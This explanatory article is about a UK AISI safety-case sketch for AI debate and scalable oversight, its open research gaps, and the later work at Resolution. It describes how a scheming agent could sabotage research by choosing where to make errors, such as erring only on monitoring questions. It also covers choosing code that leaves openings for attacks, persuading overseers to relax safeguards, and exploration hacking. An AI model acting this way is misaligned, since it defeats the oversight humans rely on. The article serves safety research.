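Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, and sabotage requires ten bad ones. The table shows how often the agent would succeed at sabotage if its errors were random, and how often it could succeed if it chose where to make them.

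| Error rate | Average errors per run | Sabotaged runs, random errors | Sabotaged runs, chosen errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | Practically all | All |
| 1% | 10 | 54% | All |
| 0.2% | 2 | 0.0045% | 20% |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | Practically none | 0.1% |

At an error rate of 0.2 per cent, the agent makes 200 errors in a hundred runs. If the errors are random, a single run almost never contains ten of them. But the agent could behave perfectly in eighty runs and make ten errors in each of the other twenty. Resetting the datacentre doesn't prevent this, because the agent doesn't need to remember earlier runs. It could, for example, make errors only on questions about how to monitor AI systems. In its research agenda, UK AISI notes that learning theory usually treats errors as random, while the worst case for safety is a model that controls when they happen.

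The second column from the right is therefore falsely reassuring if the agent is scheming. Even an error rate of 0.001 per cent would allow about one sabotaged paper every sixteen months at two runs a day. For comparison, the earlier illustration of the theorem for prover-estimator debate only limited the error rate to less than 5 per cent.

The sketch adds another check on the finished paper. The developer trains a version of the model to look for false claims, holds several debates about the paper and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. If each debate independently catches a false paper 60 per cent of the time, about 1 per cent of false papers survive five debates. If a sound paper passes each debate 98 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of sound papers survive. But if the judge has a blind spot, a false paper that gets through one debate will probably get through all five.

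An agent can also sabotage a task without making a false statement. Thousands of programs may satisfy the same request, and the agent could always pick one that leaves an opening for a later attack. AISI is looking for search methods that would make the agent choose among valid solutions at random, which it calls unexploitable search.

A co-author agreed in the comments that the fourth claim is the weakest part of the sketch. They had said too little about whether the safeguards could break down, for instance because the agent persuades someone to relax them. They spent less time on this claim because they eventually want to cover high-stakes uses, which would need a different argument. One idea is to use debates to assess many possible actions before the agent takes any. This would help with the third claim, but a single disastrous action could still get through.

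### Who is working on the gaps?

AISI turned the gaps into separate research problems, so a complexity theorist or a psychologist could work on one without taking on the whole safety case. It also set up a funding programme that offered up to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Applications have closed, and AISI considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026.

The problems have advanced at different speeds:

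| Problem in 2025 | Work since then |
|---|---|
| A protocol in which obfuscated arguments don't pay | Proofs for prover-estimator debate (2025, corrected in 2026) and sensitivity-based debate (2026), both only for robust arguments |
| Less dependence on stability | A proof that fragile arguments are expensive to check for any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box |
| Systematic human error | A proposed rule that lets Bob block some questions, with no settled way to choose how many |
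| Exploration hacking | Models that researchers trained to hold back, for testing ways to detect and prevent it |
| Evidence that debate training works | Better accuracy in mathematics with free-form debate, but little learning in small models with prover-estimator debate |

Theoretical work has progressed the most, partly because researchers can prove theorems without access to a frontier model. Work on human judgment and exploration still consists mostly of proposals and early tests. AISI also wanted a set of questions to test whether obfuscated arguments arise in practice, and a definition of honesty that doesn't treat every mistake as a lie.

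Some of the people behind the sketch have since left AISI. Irving and Pfau are among the founders of Resolution, originally called Sequent. It brings together researchers from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Resolution hopes to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million and have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Debate is now one of several research areas, alongside learning theory, game theory and the study of models' personalities. Resolution plans to have AI systems do much of the research, and expects this to work best for theoretical research because a computer can check a formal proof.

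Irving told Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an interview recorded on 29 June 2026, that nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified setting, that scalable oversight would keep working for superintelligent systems. He also said that there is still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. Current models become less accurate after a few turns of debate, so he thinks experiments with them reveal little about much stronger debaters. He believes the leading AI companies are relying on a mixture of training models to have good character, scalable oversight and close monitoring. He thinks this could work but knows of no strong argument that it will.

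Resolution plans to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, then bring actual training as close to those assumptions as possible. It doesn't intend to prove that debate is safe for real neural networks. One planned topic, related to the sketch's first claim, is which equilibria practical training can reach. Its founders want to study this because debate would be useless if training couldn't reach the safe ones.
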